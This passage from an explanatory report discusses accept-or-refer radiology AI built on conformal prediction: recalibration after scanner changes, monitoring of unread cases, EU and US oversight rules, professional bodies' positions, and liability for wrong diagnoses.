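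A scanner change can make coverage fail at once, as it did for the Stockholm biopsies, so a yearly check would be too slow for an accept-or-refer rule. Comparing the model's outputs before and after the change could reveal the problem within days, but the hospital would still have to refer every case until it had enough newly labelled cases to recalibrate. Each recalibration also uses a new sample, which could be unlucky in the way Kladny and colleagues describe.

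The hospital may not be free to change the threshold on its own. Brady and colleagues wrote in 2024 that users could not tune any approved AI tool locally. A new threshold leaves the neural network unchanged but alters which patients see a clinician, so a regulator could treat it as a change to the product. In the United States, a manufacturer can now get a plan for future updates approved in advance, and such a plan could in principle cover local recalibration. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list*, 10.2% of new AI clearances included such a plan by 2025.

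Monitoring is even harder, because the usual method compares the AI's output with the radiologist's report, and accepted cases, which no radiologist reads, have no report. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) describes Assess-AI, a national registry that collects AI results, patient and scanner details, and information from radiology reports. For accepted cases, a registry like this could show a change in the patients or in the AI's answers, but not whether the answers were right.

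Brady and colleagues point out that users of today's tools typically catch the AI's mistakes before a report is final. For autonomous systems, they suggest comparing one AI's results with those of others. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, tested such a monitor on nearly 3,000 head CT exams. Five extra models examined each scan, and the monitor measured how many agreed with the main AI. Warnings about low agreement consistently improved accuracy when the main AI had reported a bleed. When it had reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, false alarms often outweighed the benefit. A system that clears normal scans on its own would leave these no-bleed cases unread by a clinician.

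Random audits would find errors slowly. At the Córdoba error rate, rereading 1,000 of the unread exams would reveal about 0.5 cancers on average. Fang and colleagues report that most radiology AI in use lacks robust monitoring even though clinicians still see its output.

The hospital would also need spare staff. In Córdoba, the AI strategy sent 36% of exams to radiologists. If a new scanner raised that share to 60%, radiologists would have 65% more readings to do. Brady and colleagues want hospitals to be able to switch off an autonomous system quickly when it fails. Switching off the Córdoba system would have meant 62,602 readings instead of 22,768, almost three times as many. A hospital that had cut its staff to match the lower workload could not safely switch the system off.

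### Rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act classes most AI-based diagnostic devices as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the right training and authority.

The Act does not state that a person must check every diagnosis. A hospital could argue that trained staff provide enough oversight for unread singletons if they supervise the system as a whole and can stop it. A critic could answer that staff cannot override a result they have not seen. The Act requires two people to confirm each match only when AI is used to identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, which suggests that its drafters did not expect every AI result to be checked individually.

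These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, the main rules are those for medical devices, under which ChestLink has been on sale since 2022.

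In the United States, the rules depend on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts the software as a medical device. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which tools for clinicians are exempt. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation on the guidance, lists four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with ordinary medical information such as symptoms and test results. It must also support a clinician's decision instead of directing it, and let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation.

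Most systems in conformal prediction research analyse images or signals such as ECGs, so they would count as devices however they displayed their results. For software that works from symptoms and laboratory values, a list of possible diagnoses meets the condition about supporting a decision, while a single specific diagnosis does not. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

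One of the agency's examples resembles a prediction set. The software gives several possible diagnoses, or a single one when the alternatives are highly improbable. A conformal prediction set can contain only one diagnosis even when an alternative is fairly probable. With the entry requirement of 0.40 from the earlier skin-lesion example, a patient with probabilities of 0.61 for mole and 0.39 for melanoma would get the singleton "mole".

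The example also assumes that a clinician reviews and finalises the diagnosis, so it does not cover a singleton that the hospital accepts without a clinician's review. Software for urgent decisions is not exempt either, because the FDA considers automation bias worse when clinicians have little time to weigh other information.

The FDA can still authorise a device that works without a clinician's review. IntuitionLabs names LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. It checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, and a clinic can use the result to decide whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Its authorisation covers one product and one use, so it would not extend to a hospital's own accept-or-refer rule.

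AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* describes a recent product that drafts chest X-ray reports and leaves final approval to a radiologist. The designation can speed up the FDA's review but is not FDA approval.

Professional bodies have been wary of autonomous AI. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that the American College of Radiology and the RSNA once asked the FDA to hold off on creating approval routes for it. Their request included tools that only identify normal exams. The later statement by Brady and colleagues, which both organisations joined, sets conditions instead. It calls for strict performance standards, continuous monitoring, a simple way to disable the system and a way for people to identify the actions the AI has taken. It also acknowledges that methods for continuous monitoring are not yet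 mature.

The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists asks its members to supervise AI tools closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*. In an informal poll described in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% of respondents agreed that current AI was not good enough for totally autonomous interpretation of chest X-rays. Some of them might still accept a product like ChestLink, because clearing only the most obviously normal X-rays is a much easier task.

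### Who is answerable for a wrong singleton

Malpractice claims usually concern whether a clinician met an acceptable standard of care, but no clinician makes the diagnosis when a singleton goes unread. Brady and colleagues write that liability for AI errors may extend beyond the clinician to the developer and the institution that introduced the system.

It is unclear how to divide responsibility for AI errors. Radiology Business' *Radiologists debate the merits of AI for work list triage* quotes Manoj Tanwar and Sandeep Bodduluri of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, who warn that responsibility "can become complicated" when AI fails to flag a critical case. They were discussing software that changes the order in which radiologists read scans. The problem is harder when no radiologist reads the scan, because none will find the error later. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach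 finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that Elías-Cabot and colleagues called for research on the legal questions that unread exams raise.

Responsibility would probably depend on why the label was wrong. A patient would have a stronger case against the developer if the model failed on the type of scan it was sold for. The case against the hospital would be stronger if it had calibrated the system with poor labels or kept an old threshold after replacing a scanner.

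The most difficult case is an error that occurs when everything works as intended. A singleton error rate of 1% means the hospital expects ten wrong labels in every 1,000 it accepts. The hospital could argue that clinicians would have made more mistakes overall, and a patient with a wrong label could reply that a clinician would have caught it. They could both have been right in Córdoba, where the AI strategy found 30 more cancers than standard reading but would have left unread the scans of 11 women whose cancers radiologists saw.

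The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give patients a clearer claim against software manufacturers. It treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It is unclear whether one wrong label makes software defective if its overall error rate is within the published limit. A company that substantially modifies a product can also take on the manufacturer's liability, and this might apply to a hospital that sets its own conformal threshold.

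A hospital could avoid some of this uncertainty by having a clinician sign off on every singleton. The clinician would then share responsibility for the AI's errors, including any they missed in a quick review.
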